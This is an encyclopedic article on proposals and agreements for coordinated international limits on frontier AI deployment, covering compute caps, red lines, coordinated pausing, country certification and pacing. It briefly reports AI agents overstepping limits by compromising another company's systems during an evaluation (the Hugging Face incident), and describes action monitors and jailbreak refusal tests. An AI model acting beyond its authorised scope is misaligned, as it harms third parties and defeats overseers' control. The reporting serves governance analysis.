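# Coordinated international limits on the deployment of frontier AI capabilities

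## What a limit on deployment is

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Today these are large models that write software, operate other programs and work through long tasks with little supervision. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international agreements to govern them. One proposal is that states should jointly decide how widely companies may release the strongest capabilities and what people may do with them. A deployment limit is a rule of this kind. It sets who may use a capability, for what, at what scale or with how much autonomy.

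There is no agreed definition of frontier AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term for "particularly capable" general-purpose AI and don't define it more precisely. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability. It sets no threshold for a model's size or training, on the grounds that the frontier shifts as models improve and as people give them new tools and permissions. That is sensible in a survey, but a treaty would need a more precise definition because a government cannot follow a rule without knowing which models it covers.

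A capability is something a model can do, such as finding vulnerabilities in software, whether or not its developer lets anyone use it for that. Deployment means making a model available for use, inside or outside the company that built it. Training is the earlier process in which the model learns from data and acquires its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Both stages take compute, the work that chips do to train or run a model. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A model has open weights when its developer has published its weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run and change the model.

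### Why anyone wants one

The most concrete evidence from 2026 comes from computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker must complete 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. In April, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version of the same model had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a second test range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

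With ten attempts each, 3 against 6 is a noisy comparison. The firmer finding is that two companies' models could finish at all. The ranges are also easier than real targets, because the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. For this reason, the AI Security Institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. Sceptics have gone further and accused Anthropic of exaggeration. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This makes Mythos Preview less special but hardly makes the capability less worrying. It also exposes a weakness in any restriction that Anthropic imposes alone, which would bind only Anthropic's model.

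The evidence on hardened targets comes from OpenAI. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, classes a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, would meet this threshold. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra did, the first of its models to do so. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands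 on the underlying machine. It also chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the result, so the designation is weaker evidence than an outside examination would be. Still, it went somewhat against the company's interests, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

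### Limits on training and limits on use

Draft treaties on AI mostly limit training rather than deployment. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most regulate the development of models whose training takes more than a set amount of compute. A much-cited 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues follows the same pattern. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes that draft's two main parts as chip controls and restrictions on research. Many proposals limit deployment indirectly, by requiring models above the threshold to pass tests whose results decide whether the developer may train them further or deploy them.

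Starting with training makes sense because compute is physical, comes through a concentrated supply chain, and is easy to count. A model that is never trained also doesn't need to be guarded. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that it would be far easier to avoid training a dangerous model than to contain one afterwards.

A ceiling on training does nothing about models that already exist, such as Mythos Preview and Astra. It also does not stop progress beneath the ceiling. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a training limit throughout and concedes that better data and algorithms would keep improving models under it. A deployment limit governs the use of a capability that already exists, so people can still use it in the ways the rule permits. The drawback is that the holder keeps the weights and could lift the restriction at any time, which gives a rival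 state good reason to worry.

Some recent work treats deployment as something to regulate in its own right. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

### Five things a limit can restrict

Access is the simplest thing to restrict. Under Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. The partners were to use it for defensive security work. A limit on access depends only on who the user is, so it is easy to state, but it fails as soon as an approved user lends out an account.

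A developer can instead release the model to everyone with some of its functions switched off. Anthropic did this in June 2026, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

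Restricting compute is a less obvious way to limit deployment. The number of chips that run a model determines how many copies can work at once and how long each can spend on a problem. The time per problem matters a great deal. In its standard cyber tests, the AI Security Institute allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Without that cap, the newest models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate its measure. On the simulated networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected scores to keep rising beyond that. Limiting compute therefore, in effect, limits capability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists a hypothetical international rule under which developers would refrain from large-scale deployment of a model while it poses unmanageable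 security risks. The paper uses "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months, but acknowledges that a frontier model may be dangerous at a smaller scale.

Autonomy is how much a model may do before a person has to check its work. OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra that checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops actions that look unauthorised. In ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task ends instead. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security.

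Publication of the weights differs from the other four because, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, it cannot be reversed. It also ends the developer's control over the other four, since whoever downloads the weights decides who uses the model, which functions stay on, how much compute it gets and how much it does unsupervised. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which a model's openness would depend on its demonstrated safety and the risks of the context. A limit on weights could use such tiers, or it could ban publication outright above some level of capability.

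### From one company's rule to a shared limit

Except for the proposals, all of these cases are decisions by a company about its own product, which it can reverse when it likes. A state can also order a restriction, as when American export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June 2026. Such an order binds only those under the state's jurisdiction.

Several states may also pass similar laws without any agreement between them, but the resulting rules tend to differ. As Scholefield and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while an American executive order under President Biden imposed reporting duties only above 10^26. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have exceeded only the European threshold. Most states have no settled way of controlling deployment at all. The World Internet Conference examined public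 information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for mitigating risks, constraining permissions and controlling deployment.

A shared international limit is a rule that states adopt together and commit to one another to follow. Coordination requires a common threshold and assurance that other states are keeping to it. According to Baker and colleagues, a state that restrains its own developers while others carry on weakens its own industry and still faces the hazards from foreign systems. Such a state will want to know that the others are holding back too, so coordination has to include some way of finding out. The World Internet Conference uses "coordination" to cover shared evidence on risks, records of who is accountable and joint response to incidents.

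A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A political declaration is a joint statement of intent without that legal force, such as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published on 10 November. A party is a state that has joined an agreement. Compliance is conduct that matches what a party agreed to, whatever the reason for it. Verification is how parties check one another's compliance. Enforcement is action against a party that breaks the rule or a state that stays outside it. Institutions often separate verification from enforcement. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states divert nuclear material and refers apparent breaches to the UN Security Council, which decides how to respond.

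### Three hard cases

The definition of deployment used here includes a company's use of a model on its own premises, even if it never releases the model. This is broader than the everyday meaning, but recent experience supports it. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, weeks before any customer could use the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment test (a check that the model acts as its developer intends) that such models must pass before internal use. A rule that covered only public products would also leave room for cheating. Baker and colleagues mention disinformation farms and cyberattack operations as large deployments that an inspector would never find by examining products on sale.

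It can be unclear whether testing a model counts as deploying it. During what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, its agents compromised another company's systems in the middle of a cybersecurity evaluation. The model was under test and had no customer, but it was acting on real computers. A limit meant to cover such events should mention evaluations explicitly.

The second case is a model well behind the frontier that someone runs in a million copies. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a usable flaw in some system. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a thousand copies succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent, and a million copies would find around a thousand flaws. Real attempts are not independent, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, so the true figures would be lower, and for some tasks zero. Even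 so, a rule that assesses one copy at a time would miss the danger. The model is not frontier AI by the strict wording, so a limit on access to frontier models would not cover it, though a limit on compute would. Negotiators would have to choose which kind of limit they mean.

The third is a public model that refuses dangerous requests, as Astra has been since September. Astra has Critical-level capability and is broadly released, so a rule against deploying Critical models would forbid it. A rule against deploying Critical functions might not, depending on how well the refusals hold. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick the model into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The function is therefore restricted rather than absent, although the remaining 8.5 per cent is not the share of attackers who would succeed,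 because the test requests are not a sample of real ones and further filters and monitoring stand behind the model's refusals. An agreement that accepted refusals as compliance would need to specify the minimum refusal rate, whose test to use, and how often to repeat it.

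## Proposed international limits

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and company leaders have proposed five main kinds of international limit on frontier AI. They differ mostly in what triggers the limit: a forbidden use, a test result, a country's regulatory record, an amount of compute or the overall speed of progress. Most of the proposals predate the release of any model like Astra, and few include measures for a dangerous model that is already on sale.

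### Red lines

A red line is an AI behaviour or use that an agreement would forbid outright. In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on a set of them by the end of 2026. It asked for clear and verifiable lines, with robust enforcement, that would hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds. The agreement would build on existing international frameworks and on promises that companies had already made.

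Governments would also decide what to prohibit. The call lists dangers, including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children, but no specific prohibitions. This makes it easy to support but leaves the difficult work of defining the prohibitions undone. An AI attack on a power grid is simple enough to define and forbid, but mass unemployment would result from many lawful uses combined, and it is hard to see which of them a government would ban.

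A red line on use limits deployment only narrowly. If states forbade AI attacks on power grids, a company could still sell a model capable of such an attack, as long as nobody used it that way. A red line on model behaviour takes effect earlier. If states forbade models that copy themselves onto other computers without permission, a developer would have to check for this behaviour before release, and probably during training.

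The Paris Declaration of November 2026 does not meet the call's terms, because it is neither binding nor robustly enforced. States would have only weeks to reach a binding agreement by 31 December. Scholefield and colleagues report that sceptics of AI treaties point to the "painstaking process" of negotiating and ratifying them and to the rivalry between the states that matter most.

### Pausing when a test finds danger

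*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that frontier developers coordinate pauses triggered by evaluations, which are tests for dangerous capabilities. These might include cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, a model's ability to spread copies of itself. Scholefield and colleagues report that the test results would govern both release and further training.

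Companies have since adopted the testing but not the coordination. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI report evaluating their models for some of these capabilities, which their risk policies also mention. But OpenAI's pause on Astra followed its own rules, and no international agreement required its competitors to stop as well.

Scholefield and colleagues would place a similar duty on states. Their Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) would apply to models whose training compute passes a threshold set and revised by national AI safety institutes. The institutes would evaluate each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well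 as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

Compute is only a filter here, so the decision relies heavily on the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has itself said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. It might answer difficult biology questions and still be little help to an amateur who wants to make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests that settle the matter, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with a model's help. Such a trial would presumably take much longer than a set of exam questions, which matters when a company wants to release the model within a month.

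Because these tests are so inconclusive, the burden of proof matters a lot. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to show that it is safe, ideally by explaining how it reaches its conclusions, though they acknowledge that nobody can do this yet. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is ambiguous about who bears the burden. An institute "should be convinced" that the model poses no unacceptable risk, but the state must order a pause only if the institute determines that it does, which leaves unsettled what happens when the institute cannot tell.

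They also require only a pause in development and do not mention withdrawing a model that customers already use. The main duty would therefore not cover a dangerous capability discovered after release.

A variant by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024) replaces the compute threshold with judgements about risk. Above a "tolerable" level of risk, only an international joint laboratory could develop a model, and above an "unacceptable" level nobody could until adequate safeguards existed. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international laboratory. They concede that even their own version may need the public and policymakers to see the danger differently, since people may respond only after concrete harm. They therefore want companies to report incidents now, before any treaty exists.

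### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an outside body certify countries rather than models. As Scholefield and colleagues describe the scheme, an International AI Organisation would check whether each state's regulation met international standards. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Within a certified state, firms would need a licence to train models above a compute threshold, which Trager and colleagues suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP. Cloud companies could turn away customers without a licence.

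The scheme can start without a treaty. Trager and colleagues point to the International Organization for Standardization and to ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and numbers. Both use standards to influence what governments do. The new organisation could belong to the United Nations, or be independent and even non-governmental.

A refusal to trade limits deployment by closing some markets to a model. However, a company in an uncertified state could still sell at home and to other uncertified states. The limit applies to sales, and it is unclear whether giving away open weights would count as trade. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a military's own hacking tools.

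The trade rule's strength also depends on which states apply it. If the United States and China both held certificates, Scholefield and colleagues argue, other states would have a strong incentive to join. If the United States stayed out, the certified states would have to give up Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and it is difficult to imagine many governments imposing that on their businesses.

Nobody has set up the International AI Organisation. The closest existing rule is probably the European Union's AI Act, which bars non-compliant systems from the EU's internal market. But the Act applies to individual systems, so a company from a badly regulated country can still sell in Europe if its system complies.

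### Compute caps

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the most sweeping limit. Each state would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Anyone developing or using a system trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards, such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. A separate clause would ban human-level AI and "other forms of highly dangerous" systems, whatever their training compute. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling.

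Taken literally, Miotti's draft would have ended a good deal of ordinary AI use, since between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). No government adopted it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher and colleagues wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, includes the same ceiling but does not ban the use of existing models.

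The MIRI draft agreement aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Anyone could train a model below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Above that, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Further training of models that predate the agreement would be illegal above 10^23 FLOP, because it is feasible to prevent large modifications to published weights but not their use.

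Other proposals set different limits. Scholefield and colleagues record those proposed by the campaign group PauseAI and by Tolga Bilge. Bilge's draft treaty would allow only an international laboratory to carry out training above 10^23 FLOP.

| Proposal | Oversight begins (FLOP) | Ban begins (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^21 | 10^24 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 |
| Bilge | 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
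| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | no figure |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | no figure |

The lowest and highest proposed compute thresholds for oversight differ by a factor of 10,000. Nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, so the figures mostly reflect how cautious each author is. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and deliberately choose a low limit, which DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would already have exceeded. They would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and evaluations can only be run on an existing model. A compute limit can apply before training starts.

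The draft's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP has a practical basis. States would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, one H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so 16 of them would take just over a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to break the rules by accident, and cheating with a small unmonitored cluster would be slow. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the ceiling in under three hours.

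These limits would not stay safe for long, because algorithms are improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, just above the reporting threshold. The MIRI draft would therefore also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea and that they are not excited about it. But without such a ban, the cap would have to be lowered often, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

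An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its only members at first and would have to agree on every decision. Either could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. The head of that body could change a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely. Its council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and decides most matters by majority. A planned training run may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within thirty days. The later version is stricter and more realistically reflects who has the chips, but it gives all other states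 very little say over rules they would have to obey.

The MIRI draft covers deployment in the least detail. The parties would promise not to deploy superintelligence, but they could keep running existing models, and inspectors would check that chips were not doing forbidden training. Scher and colleagues left out controls on inference (running a trained model) because these would be more invasive. Their reasoning holds only if governments act early. They write that once someone has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, an agreement must also control its use.

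An August 2025 proposal would limit AI training but not the running of existing models, on the grounds that running them would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes the same limits on training. Astra, which arrived a year after the proposal, won't necessarily cause a catastrophe, but its skill at cyberattack makes the lack of limits on running models harder to defend.

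Scher and colleagues also sketch how states might reach the agreement in six stages. They call it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

1. The United States and China declare certain uses of AI off limits and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips at home.
2. They open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year, and notify each other before large training runs and deployments.
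3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them, while other countries make commitments of their own.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They put the solutions into practice and develop superintelligence safely.

The path starts with what is in effect a red line, so a state could favour both designs. It is also the only part of the proposal that lists large deployments as reportable in their own right. The difficulty is how long negotiations could take. START, the nuclear arms treaty of 1991, followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. If algorithms improved threefold each year for nine years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of almost 20,000, and none of the draft's thresholds would correspond to the same capabilities as they do now.

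Scher and colleagues expect the agreement to cost industry money, sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also worry that a state that broke away could use the remaining chips to build superintelligence before others could react. The annotated earlier version describes its numbers as guesses and its authors as neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

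Above all, Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they repeated this in July 2026, when the work appeared in conference proceedings. MIRI replies that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a near miss or a surge of public support could change it. Some policies have gained support this way, but political will was also missing for policies that were never adopted.

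### Pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. His reasons were that AI systems were starting to help build their own successors and that OpenAI's agents had got out of hand in the Hugging Face incident. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that more powerful agents of this kind could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

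He does not want to stop training. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on safety. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access, like that of an employee. They check whether the company follows its stated practices in training and deployment, and they report incidents.
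- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Companies would have to agree on the second step among themselves, with help from governments. Only the third step would be an international limit in the sense used here. A limit on the rate of progress is also harder to write than a ceiling. The parties would have to agree on a measure of capability, a period to measure it over, and what happens when a company makes a large advance by accident.

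Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is close to a pure deployment limit, and companies could adopt it quickly. However, it would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company that keeps a model from the public can still use it to build the next one.

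Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the call for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither reply was a full endorsement of the plan.

Governments were less welcoming, according to a second-hand account in Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected a slowdown because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. Amodei's own position invites that reading, since he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. Export controls might give the United States something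 to trade in a negotiation, but China has no obvious reason to accept a shared limit whose stated purpose includes keeping it behind.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Amodei presents his five elements as a minimum. The review calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and objects to the company's strategy of leading by example. Anthropic has to stay near the front to set the example, which thezvi believes encourages others to race too.

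### One model under all five designs

Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model that can break into well-defended networks without human help. A copy runs on one server with eight H100 chips. The company wants to sell access to anyone.

A red line against AI attacks on infrastructure would make it a crime for customers to carry out such attacks, and perhaps for a company to knowingly help them, but companies could still release and sell AI systems capable of the attacks. To prevent that, governments would have to forbid offering the capability, which would also take it away from people who test their own networks for weaknesses.

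Coordinated pausing would stop the release if the company had joined the scheme and its tests revealed the skill. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves its compute threshold open, so the outcome would depend on where the institutes set it. At 10^23 FLOP, they would examine the model and could trigger a pause, but at 10^25 the model would be too small for them to examine.

Under certification, the model would also fall below the suggested licensing threshold of 10^24 FLOP. A company in a certified state could release it unless the international standards covered smaller models too. If the company were in an uncertified state, certified states would have to restrict imports of the model, but the company could sell it everywhere else.

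Miotti's draft would put the model in the regulated band, so the company could sell it after showing adequate safeguards. The clause on "highly dangerous" systems might still forbid it, because these include any that pose severe risks to global or national security, a description that fits this model quite well. But each state would apply that description to its own companies, and a government that wanted the model for its own hackers might decide that it doesn't apply.

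The MIRI draft would be the most likely to stop the model if training had not yet begun. The company would need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors to train at 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the technical body could halt training if worrying abilities appeared. If the company had finished training before the agreement took effect, it could keep selling access. A customer with the weights could run a copy on eight H100s outside any monitored facility, because that is half the amount the draft would require a state to declare. The customer could also train the model further for attacks, using up to 10^22 FLOP, without telling anyone.

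If the company had given outside evaluators access, pacing would give them a good chance of finding the capability before release. Common standards might then require the company to withhold the model. Until such standards exist, the company could still sell the model after hearing the evaluators' findings.

A tenfold increase in training compute, to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would change the result most under the compute caps. Miotti's draft would then forbid the model at every stage, from training to use, and the MIRI draft would forbid training it. Making the model cheaper to run would change almost nothing, because none of the five designs has a trigger that depends on how many copies a company runs. Yet a low running cost would let an attacker use thousands of copies at once.

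## What governments and companies have agreed to so far

None of the five designs is in force. Since 2024, companies and governments have made narrower promises, nearly all of them not legally binding. The table compares the main ones by whether they limit deployment, whether they are legally binding, whether an outsider could detect a breach, and whether a breach would have consequences beyond damage to reputation.

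| Promise | Limits deployment? | Binding? | Breach detectable? | Breach costly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Yes, above each company's own threshold | No | Partly | No |
| Norwegian-Finnish call, September 2026 | No | No | Nothing to breach | No |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | No | Yes, if one side stops talking | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No | By an auditor | No |
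| Paris Call, November 2026 | Barely | No | Partly | No |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Yes, for military decisions | No | Hardly | No |

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK and South Korean governments secured the commitments, and the UK stressed that the signatories included Chinese and Emirati firms. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Zhipu.ai and G42 alongside Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). No later promise by companies has brought American and Chinese developers together in this way.

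Each company would publish a safety framework with thresholds for its models' risks. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the company itself would decide which risks were intolerable unless mitigated. If safeguards could not keep a risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in Prothom Alo.

This limits both deployment and training. However, each company sets its own threshold, estimates the risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its Critical threshold in cybersecurity and released the model anyway, with refusals and monitoring that it considered sufficient. OpenAI kept the Seoul promise if it is right about those safeguards, but no outside body has the authority to rule that it is wrong.

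In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped the company's pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which makes no exception for a close competitor. It is less clear whether Anthropic has broken its promise. Anthropic would break it only by going ahead with a model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold, and it can move that threshold. The change shows that a company holding back alone faces the same problem as a state that does so.

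Outsiders know about Anthropic's change because the company publishes its policy. They would have much more trouble catching a company that kept its policy unchanged but underestimated a risk. Even if they caught it, the company would face no penalty under the Seoul commitments.

At the end of the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI development and deployment, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. This would include agreeing on when a model's capabilities posed "severe risks" without safeguards. Shared thresholds would have stopped each company from choosing its own. More than two years later, governments were still calling for thresholds without saying what they should be.

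### A treaty and a disputed statement

One international agreement on AI, the Council of Europe's framework convention, has legal force. The United States and the United Kingdom signed it in September 2024, and Canada signed in February 2025. BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* describes it as a set of common guidelines for countries to follow when they write AI policy. The convention binds only the states that ratify it, and it sets no shared limit on the use of frontier capabilities.

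Canada signed during the AI Action Summit in Paris, where governments also issued a non-binding Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI. China signed it, according to a list from Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025), but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

Britain and the United States rejected the Paris AI summit agreement for different reasons. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported that the British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could hold the industry back. A more detailed text might have persuaded Britain to sign but made the United States even less willing.

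### The Norwegian-Finnish call

On 21 September 2026, the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland launched an appeal for governments to take to the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa.

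The leaders ask for three things:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

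The request for mandatory testing is addressed to companies, but only governments can make testing mandatory. The text also does not require companies to hold back models that fail, so a state could honour every part of the call and still let its companies deploy any model they had tested.

Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is somewhat generous at this stage, because the agency works under agreements that states have accepted. The call is only a request that states consider whether they want an institution at all, so it creates no obligations they could breach. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call neither specifies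 the thresholds nor creates a testing regime.

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. The call is probably most useful as a record of how many other governments want an international body and what functions they would give it.

### The White House accord

Eight days later, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. His administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

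The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It covers how a company supervises itself, so a company with excellent controls could still release a dangerous capability to everyone. Because it has an external auditor, the accord is more likely than the Seoul commitments to expose a breach. But other governments would benefit only if they received the auditor's findings, and a purely American accord gives them no right to those.

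### The Paris Call

The Paris Declaration, also known as the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is a political declaration. It came out of a meeting that President Macron of France held, partly by video, on 9 November 2026.

Reports differ on who signed. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) repeats the Canadian government's list in full. The list names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Four civil society organisations also signed.

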